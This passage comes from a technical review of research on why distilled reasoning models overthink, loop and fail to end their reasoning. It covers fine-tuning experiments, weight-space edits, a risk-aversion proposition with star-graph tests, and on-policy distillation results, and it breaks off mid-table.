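A direct experiment avoids most of these problems by changing one model and comparing it with itself. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) study questions that lack a piece of information needed to answer them. In one test, they ask for the values of 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*). The sensible reply is a sentence or two explaining that the question has no definite answer. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,757 tokens per response and recognised in only 6% of its final answers that information was missing. In a similar case, asked only "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

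Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the formulas. They then tested it on ordinary GSM8K word problems and on 582 from which they had removed a necessary number. Its responses to both became much longer. Before the training, it had written about the same amount on both versions. Afterwards, it wrote more on the incomplete ones and was less likely to point out that something was missing.

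The training set contained no word problems and no questions with a correct answer, and its fifty examples were far too few to teach a model much mathematics. The model must have learned a way of responding and applied it to other kinds of questions, including ones it could already answer briefly. Fan and colleagues suggest that the habit begins in the teacher, when reinforcement learning rewards correct answers without adequately limiting length, and that distillation then passes it to other models.

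The experiment shows less clearly which feature of the traces caused this. DeepSeek-R1's responses to the formulas are long and full of doubt, and none of them reaches a correct answer and stops. A student trained on them might write more because it copied the hesitation or because its training examples had no confident endings. Training a second copy of the model on 50 brief refusals to the same formulas would help separate the effect of the traces from the effect of fine-tuning on odd questions. GSM8K problems also take several steps, so longer responses to them don't show that the model would have written more on "2+3". Still, 50 examples were enough to change the model's behaviour on ordinary questions, and DeepSeek's students trained on about 600,000 traces.

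### Changing only the teacher's style

Kim and colleagues varied the style of the training solutions while keeping the problems and the student the same. Each of their blended teachers, described earlier, is a weighted average of the weights of a reasoning model and a model that answers briefly:

$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

Here $\theta_R$ is the reasoning model and $\theta_I$ the brief one. The teacher is the reasoning model at $\lambda = 0$ and the brief model at $\lambda = 1$, and Kim and colleagues also used four blends in between. Blending works because both models in a pair descend from the same original model, so their weights correspond. Kim and colleagues used three pairs, with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The reasoning models in the smallest and largest pairs were themselves distilled from a DeepSeek model.

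The teachers' solutions shorten unevenly as $\lambda$ rises. In the 1.5B pair, the average training solution falls from 1,348 words at $\lambda = 0$ to 679 at 0.2 and 289 at 0.4. Reflective markers fall from 15.5 per 1,000 words to 5.0 and then 1.0. By 0.4, this teacher has also stopped producing a separate reasoning trace. The teachers in the other two pairs stop between 0.4 and 0.8.

The students were three conventional models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Combining them with the three pairs of teachers gives nine cases. The training problems were the ones described earlier, none of which needed a long solution. These are averages over the nine cases on 200 problems from MATH-500:

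| Student | Markers per 1,000 words | Tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on the brief model's solutions | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3% |
| Trained on the reasoning model's solutions | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that students copy the length of their teacher's traces. The problems and training procedure were the same in both, and every training solution was complete and correct. Only the teacher's style differed, and the students that learned from the reasoning model wrote four times as much as the others and were right less often.

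The students' use of reflective markers also followed the teacher's at the intermediate blends, with correlations between 0.82 and 1.00 across the six values of $\lambda$. But each correlation comes from only six points, and the teacher's markers drop sharply partway along, so any student that switched from many markers to few at about the same place would show a high correlation.

### Removing and transplanting the habit

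Reflection and length both fall as $\lambda$ rises, so the outputs do not show whether a student has learned a reflective manner or just to write at length. Kim and colleagues therefore looked at how training had changed the students' weights.

They trained with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small update to add to them. In each layer, the update is the product of two thin matrices, multiplied by a constant:

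$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

With the rank $r$ set to 16, the update can change the layer's output along only 16 directions, which makes it practical to compare students of different teachers. Kim and colleagues took the students whose teachers still produced reasoning traces and looked for directions that their updates shared. They found between five and eight of the 16, depending on the case, and call this set the region.

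They then deleted the region from the students that had trained on pure reasoning solutions, using

$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^{\top})\,\Delta W$$

where the columns of $V$ are the shared directions. This subtracts the part of the update that lies in the region and leaves the rest. Reflective markers fell to between 0.2% and 10% of their previous level. Average length on MATH-500 fell from 4,820 tokens to 1,075, and accuracy rose from 13.9% to 24.7%. On GSM8K, the easier test, length fell from 3,596 tokens to 353 and accuracy rose from 34.2% to 47.6%.

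One of the published examples asks how many positive whole numbers divide 196. The unedited student tried one divisor after another, fell into a loop and hit the limit of 7,680 tokens. With the region removed, the student factorised 196 and answered correctly in 458 tokens. The selection rule required the unedited student to fail and the other to succeed, so the example illustrates the effect but adds no evidence for it.

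Deleting almost any large part of an update might undo what the student had learned, so Kim and colleagues compared deleting the region with other deletions. The table gives the share of reflective markers that remained after each deletion, averaged over the three students for each pair of teachers.

| Deleted from the update | 1.5B teachers | 4B teachers | 8B teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared region | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
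| Directions outside the region | 68% | 51% | 118% |
| The update's strongest components | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Random directions within the update | 29% | 4% | 24% |

Deleting directions outside the region had far less effect, but in some cases too little of the update lay outside the region to make an equal cut. The other two comparisons are stricter tests. With the 4B teachers, deleting random directions worked almost as well as deleting the region. Kim and colleagues conclude that deleting the region worked clearly better than deleting the update's strongest components only for the students of the 1.5B teachers and for one student of the 8B teachers. With the two larger pairs of teachers, deleting the region also brought the student's accuracy back to within 1.3 points of its level before distillation, so the region may hold the reflective style in particular, or it may just hold most of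 what the student learned.

Another control tested whether brevity alone explained the gain in accuracy. The unedited students' responses were cut off at the length the edited students wrote, and the students had to answer at that point. Their accuracy was 16.0%, well below the 24.7% achieved by deleting the region. The edited students were therefore writing differently, with solutions that fit within the shorter length.

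The 1.5B teachers provide the only clear test of style against length. Between $\lambda = 0$ and 0.2, the training solutions halve in length but keep the format of a reasoning trace, and the students' updates retain about half of the region. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the solutions shorten by a similar proportion but lose the format, and the updates retain less than a fifth. The second step removes about 2.5 times as much of the region as the first. This suggests that students learn a style of reasoning more than a length, but it is a single comparison, and Kim and colleagues chose their measure of retention after seeing other results.

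They also tried the reverse, adding the region's part of the update from a student of the reasoning model to a student of the brief model. At its original strength, this did little with the 1.5B and 8B teachers. At double strength, reflective markers appeared in the first 300 words in all nine cases, but the students completed only 0% to 23% of their responses, compared with 78% to 96% before the addition. Most of the responses looped. On the question about 196, the student repeated a false factorisation until it reached the limit.

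The students trained on reasoning solutions completed only 37% of their own responses on average, so they had little ability to stop that a transplant could carry over. The results therefore don't show that the habit of checking and the ability to stop are stored in different places. Adding the students' whole update, scaled to match, also produced early markers in eight of the nine cases and seldom led to a finished solution. At still higher strengths, every transplant degenerated into repeated strings. Kim and colleagues decided to count markers in the first 300 words after they saw that the transplants looped.

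The evidence is also limited to students with at most a billion parameters, and almost all of it comes from mathematics. Training changed only a low-rank update to the weights, whereas DeepSeek retrained all of its students' weights. Distillation made the student less accurate in 41 of the 54 student-teacher combinations, so these were not successful reasoning models. Kim and colleagues also removed the tags around the reasoning from the training text, so their students never saw an end-of-thinking token and could stop reasoning only by ending the whole response.

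In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) found a related pattern in three of DeepSeek's own students. They compared each student with the model it was built from, using a tool that breaks both models' activations down into a common list of features. Most features were about equally strong in both models, but those particular to the students included some for self-reflection and for checking a computation. Switching off sets of features that were active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" made the student much less likely to write those words but barely changed the original model. Strengthening a single feature made a student check its answer to "What is 5-1?" many times. Strengthening another, linked to drawing conclusions, made it continue the sequence 16, 32, 48 after very little reasoning.

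The steering results were demonstrated on individual questions. Kim and colleagues also cite work showing that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few cue words inserted into ordinary text. Baek and Tegmark add evidence that distillation gave these students internal checking features that their original models lacked, and that these features affect how long the students' answers to a trivial sum are.

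### Why a copy can be worse than the original

As Pipis and colleagues argue about looping, copying alone cannot explain a student that does worse than its teacher. Kim and colleagues' results raise the same problem. Their students learned from solutions that averaged 2,100 to 3,100 tokens, but wrote 2,800 to 7,000 and looped in 14% to 80% of their responses. The test problems were harder than the training problems, which may explain some of the extra length. But all the training solutions were complete, so the students had no endless loops to copy.

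A defender of the copying view can reply that a student may copy some parts of a trace better than others. In Kim and colleagues' training solutions, the reasoning models used 13 to 16 reflective markers per 1,000 words, while each solution ended only once. A student therefore gets many more examples of hesitating than of finishing. In the calculation with $s$, suppose the teacher stops after a round with probability 0.25 and the student learns 0.05 instead. The student will average 20 rounds where the teacher averages four, even if each round looks just like the teacher's. On this account, the student copies the content of the extra text from the teacher but writes more of it because it has learned one small part of the teacher's behavior, when to stop, inaccurately.

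If this reply is right, copying is not the whole explanation, because a badly learned stopping probability is a case of imperfect learning. But this matters less for trivial queries than for hard problems. On S1-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 averages 646 tokens, and each of its six students averages fewer than that in its finished responses. Since these responses are no longer than the teacher's on average, only their excess over conventional models needs explaining, and copying can account for that. The responses that never finish are harder to explain by copying.

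## The case that small students fall into loops because they learn imperfectly

Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in learning, and their argument can be stated exactly. A student that had learned its teacher perfectly would satisfy

$$p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

for every question $x$ and every preceding text $y_{<t}$. Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the next token. The two models would then loop equally often under any rule for choosing tokens.

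The argument is sound but very general, since by this standard any difference between a student and its teacher is an error in learning. To explain looping, we also need to know which errors cause it and on which questions students make them.

### Looping rates on contest problems

How often a model loops depends heavily on temperature. If a model assigns probability $p_i$ to token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws that token with probability

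$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the software picks each token according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding makes loops hard to escape, because a model that returns to a similar point in its reasoning tends to continue in the same way.

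Pipis and colleagues gave nine reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. They drew 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They used this strict rule because nearly all the extra responses caught by a looser one (any 10-token sequence appearing 10 times) were harmless, such as ones that reused a long formula.

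These are the results with greedy decoding for seven of the models:

| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student, Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek's student, Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek's student, Llama 8B | 54% |
| DeepSeek's student, Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, student of QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, student of QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

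Only the last three rows compare students directly with their teacher, since Pipis and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek's students all trained on the same examples, so differences in the traces can't explain the fall from 76% to 37% between the smallest and largest Qwen students. Something besides size also matters, because the two 1.5B students differ by a factor of 2.5.

Raising the temperature removes most of the loops, but the OpenThinker3 students still write longer responses than QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard the added randomness as a stopgap that reduces looping without correcting the errors that cause it.

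### How a step back becomes the likeliest choice

At many points in a trace, the teacher could either take the next step of the solution or go back, for example by restating a fact or checking a result. Going back is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every problem. The next step depends on the problem, and a small student may not be able to tell the right one from other plausible steps.

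Pipis and colleagues turn this into a small theorem, Proposition 3.1. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of situation. In situation $i$, the teacher takes the correct forward step $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and the easy step $a_0$ with probability $p$. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ for the forward steps. Its average training loss is

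$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the lowest possible loss, moving a little probability from one step to another makes no difference, which requires

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{(1-p)/n}{q_i} \quad \text{for every } i$$

The solution is $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. The student goes back with exactly the teacher's probability, but it divides the probability of going forward among $n$ candidates.

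If $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the teacher goes forward with probability 0.7, so under greedy decoding it always makes progress. The student assigns probability 0.3 to the step back and only $0.7/5 = 0.14$ to each forward step, so it always goes back. If that returns it to the same situation, it will repeat the choice forever. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. It occurs whenever $n > (1-p)/p$, so at $p = 0.3$ three indistinguishable forward steps are enough.

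Applying the temperature formula to the same numbers shows how much the effect depends on greedy decoding:

| Temperature | Teacher goes back | Student goes back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | always |
| 0.6 | 20% of the time | 42% of the time |
| 1 | 30% of the time | 30% of the time |

At a temperature of 1, the student goes back no more often than the teacher, so the proposition doesn't predict any extra checking. The student may still write more, because four of its five forward steps are wrong.

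One of the real traces fits this account well. The task, from an AIME problem, is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G when twelve letters are paired up and each pair is sorted into a two-letter word. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher continue from there. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They then drew 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and used GPT-5 to judge whether each contained an idea that would advance the solution. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and only one of the student's.

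### Walks on a star-shaped graph

In a real trace, it is hard to list every possible step and its probability. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, on an artificial task with an exact definition of progress.

Each example describes a graph in which a start node leads to a hub, and five separate paths lead from the hub to five endpoints. The example lists all the connections, names one endpoint as the goal, and gives a walk from the start to the goal. At each node, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Beyond the hub there is only one way forward, so the model can look up the next node in the list. At the hub, it has to work out which of the five paths ends at the goal. Earlier research showed that Transformers trained to predict the next node fail to learn this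 choice. The hub is therefore a case of the proposition with $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$.

A network with 85 million parameters behaved much as the proposition predicts. With greedy decoding, many walks went back and forth between the start and the hub until they ran out of tokens. Only 5.5% reached the goal, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. Higher temperatures shortened the walks but raised accuracy only to about 20%, because the network had trained on walks that never left the correct path and had no practice at trying another one.

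In a second version, the training walks sometimes took a wrong path from the hub and then returned to the start. At a temperature of 1, the network trained on these walks reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.74 times a perfect learner's 24.6. Its walks were longer because randomness breaks the loop but doesn't make the network favor the correct path. The training walks take that path on half of their visits to the hub, while a network that spreads its forward probability evenly takes it on only 14%, so it needs an average of about seven visits to find it instead of two.

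When Pipis and colleagues shortened the five paths, which makes the choice at the hub easier to learn, the large network almost stopped looping and its accuracy was nearly perfect at every temperature. The shorter paths were still hard for smaller networks. With greedy decoding, a network with 14 million parameters went from the hub back to the start about 10 times per walk, and one with 7 million did so about 53 times.

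The two smaller networks also jumped back to the start more often than the proposition allows. On their own walks, they gave this jump average probabilities of 0.47 and 0.75, compared with 0.3 in the training walks. Long, looping walks count for more in these averages, but giving each walk equal weight still yields 0.36 and 0.53. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks overuse a common, simple step before they have learned the harder ones. In ordinary replies, a student that overestimates how often to check will check too much at any temperature.

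These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues retrained the networks after learning that they had mishandled padding, the filler tokens that make examples equal in length. Some details changed, including the results on overestimation, but the main conclusions did not. The error did not affect the tests of real reasoning models.

### Mistakes that persist from one attempt to the next

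Students can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another experiment on the same graph, each training walk took a random path from the hub, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, with errors of roughly 0.05, but it tended to favour the same paths on each visit. With greedy decoding, it took the path it favoured most almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal only 44% of the time.

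The network's preference for a path seems to come from what it learned, rather than from having just taken that path. Its second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never selects the second choice.

In this experiment, raising the temperature to 1 nearly eliminated the loops. The network's walks averaged 29.6 tokens, compared with 29.9 for the teacher's, and almost always reached the goal. Small persistent errors can therefore explain loops under greedy decoding, but not long replies under ordinary sampling. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried paths also removed the loops, even with greedy decoding.

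The two mechanisms can combine. In a graph with ten paths, the teacher took the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. After trying a wrong path, a student can distinguish that path from the other nine but can't distinguish those nine from each other. Its best prediction therefore gives the path it just tried the teacher's 0.125 and splits the remaining 0.875 evenly among the others, about 0.097 each. This makes the path that just failed its most likely next choice. The trained network did return to the same paths repeatedly, and with greedy decoding it reached the goal only 15% of the time.

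On an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B reached a contradiction, started again, then made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times. When QwQ-32B took over at the first contradiction, it found the mistake immediately in all five greedy continuations.

### Repeated meaning comes before repeated text

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens before a model begins to repeat itself word for word. Its benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems designed to cause loops. Some require square roots or divisions to as many as 500 decimal places, and others are long logic, planning or Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Every problem comes with an instruction to write out each step, and Duan and colleagues removed any question that a model could answer from memory. LoopBench therefore shows how loops develop but not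 how common they are on trivial queries.

All kinds of models produce loops of digits, but loops of statements are mostly a problem of reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, DeepSeek's students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters repeated statements in 45%, 37% and 36% of their responses. Conventional Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes did so in less than 1%. This fits Pipis and colleagues' account, in which a loop needs both a hard step and an easy way of going back that is common in the training text. Long reasoning traces are full of restatements and second thoughts, so a student that copies them learns easy ways of going back.

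Duan and colleagues disagree with Pipis and colleagues about size. They report no significant link between looping and either a model's size or whether it was distilled, and conclude that limited capacity is not the cause. Their example is a newer DeepSeek student built on Qwen3-8B, which looped in 15% of its responses, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B. But their comparison mixes model families with very different training. Among the three older students, the overall looping rate falls as size increases, from 62% to 56% to 50%. They did not test the 1.5B student. Size probably matters among students with the same training, but differences in training can easily outweigh its effect.

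Developers' reports are also mixed. Qwen warns that Qwen3.5-2B is more prone to thinking loops than other models in its family, even at the recommended settings. But *Jais 3* (2026) describes a training stage added to counter loops in all six models of an Arabic-centred family, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

Duan and colleagues tracked how loops formed by sorting the model's sentences into 200 clusters based on its average internal activations for each sentence. The model began to repeat itself in meaning, cycling through the same few clusters, before it repeated any text. The sentences in this phase mostly expressed doubt, often containing "But" and "Wait", and the cycle usually began when the model was stuck on the problem.

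They then built a detector to warn of loops early. For DeepSeek's 7B student, it caught 74% of loops before the text began to repeat, on average 44 sentences (about 1,660 tokens) ahead, but it also raised a false alarm on 24% of normal responses. The loops it caught therefore developed over a long stretch of unproductive text. A typical finished reply to an S1-Bench question is under 500 tokens, which is too short for such a loop to form.

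Suppressing exact repetition doesn't necessarily help a stuck model. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes edits to a model's internal workings that removed most verbatim loops, but on difficult factual questions the larger models often kept correcting themselves until they ran out of tokens. One with 31 billion parameters used thousands of tokens trying to recall the title of a television episode. It seems to have lacked that information, which edits against repetition could not supply.

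Once text begins to repeat, the repetition sustains itself. In the looping traces that Pipis and colleagues examined, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Strong teachers are vulnerable too. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) gave a Qwen3-8B teacher responses in which a student had already begun to repeat itself, and the teacher continued the pattern in 93% of cases. Imperfect learning therefore explains how a student enters a loop better than why it stays there. The result also suggests that on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and the teacher scores each token, does little to train the student to leave a loop that the teacher would itself continue.

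### Students with too few examples

The evidence so far comes mostly from greedy decoding or from problems chosen to cause loops. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether better learning also shortens responses under ordinary sampling, at a temperature of 0.6. They trained nine conventional models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to mathematics problems.

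After training on 8,000 examples, the models wrote much more and got fewer answers right. Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. With more examples, accuracy rose again and responses became shorter. The 14B model had passed its original accuracy by 16,000 examples and the 1.5B model by 32,000. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B did not regain their original accuracy even with 220,000 examples.

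Copying alone can't easily explain why students that saw more traces wrote less, because all the training sets came from the same collection and the average trace should have been about equally long in each. Luo and colleagues suggest that a student first picks up the surface habits of long reasoning and only later learns what they are for. After 8,000 examples, the share of the Qwen models' responses that contained reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. For the 1.5B and 3B models, the reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. The same effect may help explain why the s1.1 students write more than DeepSeek's.

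Luo and colleagues varied the batch size as well as the number of training examples. They used batches of 8 examples for the smallest training set and 128 for the largest, with the same learning rate. Smaller batches make training noisier, which may have caused part of the damage.

They also tested the models on arithmetic, which is closer to a trivial query. Each problem was a chain of 5 to 15 operations on whole numbers from 1 to 100. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy fell by 30%. The average does not show whether the model became wordier in general or started to loop on some problems. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the same rise would occur if about one response in five ran to the limit and the rest stayed at 600.

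*Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of students failing on much simpler requests. One had to translate a Chinese greeting, roughly "Hello, I'm happy to help, what can I do for you?" It produced a good translation, then questioned it, proposed alternatives and never gave a final answer. Another had to describe a degree in computer science without using the words "computer" or "science", and it also went through one option after another without settling on any. Yin and colleagues call this "formalistic long-time thinking", meaning that the student reproduces the form of its teacher's reasoning without the logic behind it.

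However, their measurements don't show that ordinary distillation causes this. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on solutions that conventional models had produced through a guided search. This student failed to give an answer in only 1% to 2% of tests of instruction-following. After a further stage of direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another, it gave no answer in more than 90% of the same tests. Choosing shorter responses as the favoured ones reduced the problem. In the Chinese tests, the failure rate was 32% with the longest responses and 2% with the shortest. They found no such effect of length in preliminary experiments with supervised fine-tuning alone.

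### Why the theory predicts few loops on trivial questions

If students loop because a step is too hard for them, they should rarely loop on questions without hard steps. Pipis and colleagues report results that support this. For each model, they selected the five problems it solved most often and the five it solved least often from each AIME exam, at a temperature of 0.8. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. Even the easiest AIME problems are far harder than "2+3", so the rate on trivial queries should be lower still. On the graph with shorter paths, the network that had mastered the task hardly looped at all.

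The proposition also implies that, for easy questions, this part of the theory explains nothing beyond what copying explains. On a trivial query, the student has learned the next step, so $n = 1$. It then goes forward with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3, the same probabilities as the teacher. If it still checks the sum several times, it does so because the teacher does.

DeepSeek's 1.5B student fits this pattern. With greedy decoding, it looped in 76% of its AIME responses but left only 8% of its S1-Bench responses unfinished. Imperfect learning is a plausible cause of those rare failures, but the length of the finished responses needs a different explanation.

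The theory could still account for some of the excess in finished replies. A question may be trivial for most small models but not for a particular student. The 1.5B student missed some of S1-Bench's knowledge questions, and a student that doesn't know a fact has no correct next step, so it may keep returning to the same guesses. Small or undertrained students may also check too much on all questions, as the smaller networks overused the jump back to the start. But the evidence for this so far comes from networks that had not mastered their task, and the 85-million-parameter network, which had mastered the shorter graph, jumped back slightly less often than its training walks did.

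Unlike the other models, which looped more on harder problems, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus looped more on the easier AIME problems. When Pipis and colleagues read the responses, they found that the models had often solved the problem and presented the answer, but then failed to end the response and endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." The models reached that point more often on easy problems because they solved more of them.

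## The case that small students never learn when to stop

The Phi-4 models that kept writing after presenting their answers had already solved the problem. The third explanation of overthinking is that distillation likewise leaves small students able to solve problems but poor at stopping afterward. The most direct test is *Solving Without Stopping*, from September 2026, which tracked solving and stopping in three students during training. It used on-policy distillation rather than the fine-tuning that produced DeepSeek's students.

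### Grading the student's own writing

In supervised fine-tuning, the student only continues text that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own response and the teacher scores every token.

The score compares how likely the two models were to write that token after the same preceding text:

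$$A_t = \operatorname{clip}\big(\log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),\ -1,\ 1\big)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and "clip" means that scores below −1 count as −1 and scores above 1 count as 1. Suppose the student gave its token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is about 0.59, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the raw score is about −3.9, which clipping raises to −1, and training makes the token less likely. The end-of-thinking token gets its score the same way as any other token.

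Each score covers only the next token. If a student writes "Wait" after a correct answer, the score for that word doesn't reflect the thousands of tokens that may follow. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that this biases training towards continuing. Stopping avoids all later disagreement with the teacher, but a token-by-token score doesn't reward that.

The method also doesn't check answers. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases where the reasoning went wrong but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

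### Three sizes and two starting points

*Solving Without Stopping* used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3 models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters as the students. For thinking mode, the researchers first fine-tuned each student on one of two sets of solutions to teach it the format. One set held 5,878 short solutions from an outside collection, averaging 1,530 tokens. The other held 1,524 of the teacher's own correct solutions, which averaged 4,809 tokens even though the researchers had kept only the shortest correct solution out of four for each problem.

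They then ran 142 steps of on-policy distillation, with 128 competition problems per step and a limit of 7,168 tokens per response. For comparison, they distilled pretrained-only students from the same teacher in non-thinking mode, where both models answer directly.

The tests were two American math contests, AIME 2026 and AMC23, and 200 problems from GSM8K. A response counted as correct if any answer it explicitly marked was right, even if the response never ended. This scoring separates failing to stop from failing to solve the problem.

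Students of every size became more accurate after training. Among those that started from short solutions, average accuracy rose from 53% to 65% for the 4B model, from 36% to 39% for the 1.7B and from 24% to 29% for the 0.6B. The gains came mostly from problems that a student could already solve some of the time. On every test, a trained student's single-attempt accuracy stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training.

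### The sixth training step

In non-thinking mode, nearly every response ended within the length limit throughout training. In thinking mode, the students that started from short solutions abruptly began closing their reasoning much less often at step 6, and the median response reached the length limit in the same step. Between the first five steps and the next five, the share of responses with an end-of-thinking token fell from 62% to 21% for the 4B student, from 45% to 13% for the 1.7B and from 58% to 11% for the 0.6B.

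Repeat runs collapsed at the same step, and a run with a limit of 16,384 tokens collapsed one step later. Students that started from the teacher's own solutions closed only 8% to 23% of their responses even in the first five steps, so that rate had little room to fall.

The paper gives a better explanation of why the students don't resume ending their responses than of why they cease to do so in the first place. A plausible cause is that they copy the teacher. The students had learned from solutions of about 1,500 tokens, and the teacher's own solutions are several times as long. Scores that favour the teacher's way of writing would therefore lengthen the students' reasoning until many responses reached the length limit before they ended.

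For the largest student, the limit also makes the collapse look worse than it is. In the final tests, which allowed up to 30,720 tokens, the 4B student left 28% of its responses unfinished, compared with 27% before distillation. That share rose from 39% to 54% for the 1.7B student and from 39% to 63% for the 0.6B student.

### No signal along a response that runs on

To find out why the students didn't go back to stopping, the researchers had the teacher score about a hundred responses per student from the first training step. Where a student had ended its reasoning, the teacher usually rated the end-of-thinking token as likely, with a median probability of 0.976 for the 4B student, 0.764 for the 1.7B and 0.673 for the 0.6B.

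Most responses that ran to the limit had no point where the teacher was likely to stop. Even at the point where it was most likely to stop, its probability of stopping was typically at most about 1 in 10 million. A low probability at an average point would mean little, because a good trace also contains thousands of places where stopping would be wrong. The exceptions were 7 of the 1.7B student's 40 long responses and one of the 0.6B student's 23, where the teacher's probability rose above 0.1 at least once.

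Training can therefore reinforce a stop that the student already makes, but it does almost nothing to teach the student to stop anywhere else. *Mismatch Matters* reports a similar problem for other tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability and the student low probability. The student's median probability for these tokens was about 0.0002, so they seldom appeared in its responses and were seldom scored.

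Even a strong teacher may fail to recognise when a student should wrap up, because its predictions depend on what the student has already written. In *Less is More* (2026), a teacher took over MATH-500 solutions that a weaker student had begun. After about 300 of the student's tokens, the teacher was no more accurate than the student.

In *Muted Distillation*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) show that unfinished reasoning can also make a teacher write more. They had a large Qwen3.5 teacher continue the opening part of a 4B student's reasoning on office tasks. The more of the student's text the teacher received, the longer the combined reasoning became, and words such as "wait" and "hmm" became about twice as likely during the teacher's continuation.

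They then changed what the teacher could see during training. These are the student's average output lengths on one set of tasks, questions about US Treasury documents:

| Model or training method | Tokens per task |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 19,900 |
| Student before training | 24,400 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 36,000 |
| Scores only on the student's visible output | 26,800 |
| The same, with the student's reasoning hidden from the teacher | 15,600 |

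The last two rows differ only in whether the teacher could see the student's reasoning, so the teacher's reaction to that reasoning caused much of the extra length. These tasks take many turns and are far from trivial, but the results support the finding that a teacher does little to help a student end reasoning the teacher would not have written itself.

### Which stops survive

*Solving Without Stopping* describes distillation as a filter that keeps the stops made at a correct answer and removes most of the others. The table shows this for the student models that started from short solutions.

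| Student | Responses closed, steps 1–4 | Share of those stops that were right | Responses closed late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 65% | 52% | 23% |
| 1.7B | 46% | 13% | 6% |
| 0.6B | 61% | 4% | 2% |

At first, the 0.6B student stopped almost as often as the 4B, but nearly always in the wrong place. The 4B student kept about a third of its early stops, the 1.7B about a seventh, and the 0.6B about one in 26. Students that stopped in the right place more often kept a larger share of their stops, but they were also larger models, and three students are too few to tell whether accuracy or size accounts for the difference.

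The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that responses grew too long for the limit whether or not they were right. They distilled the official Qwen3-0.6B, which had already been through Qwen's full training, for 20 steps. They then calculated what would have happened if every original response had become 1.71 times as long, the factor that gives the observed number of responses cut off at the limit.

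| | Stopped, right | Stopped, wrong | Did not stop |
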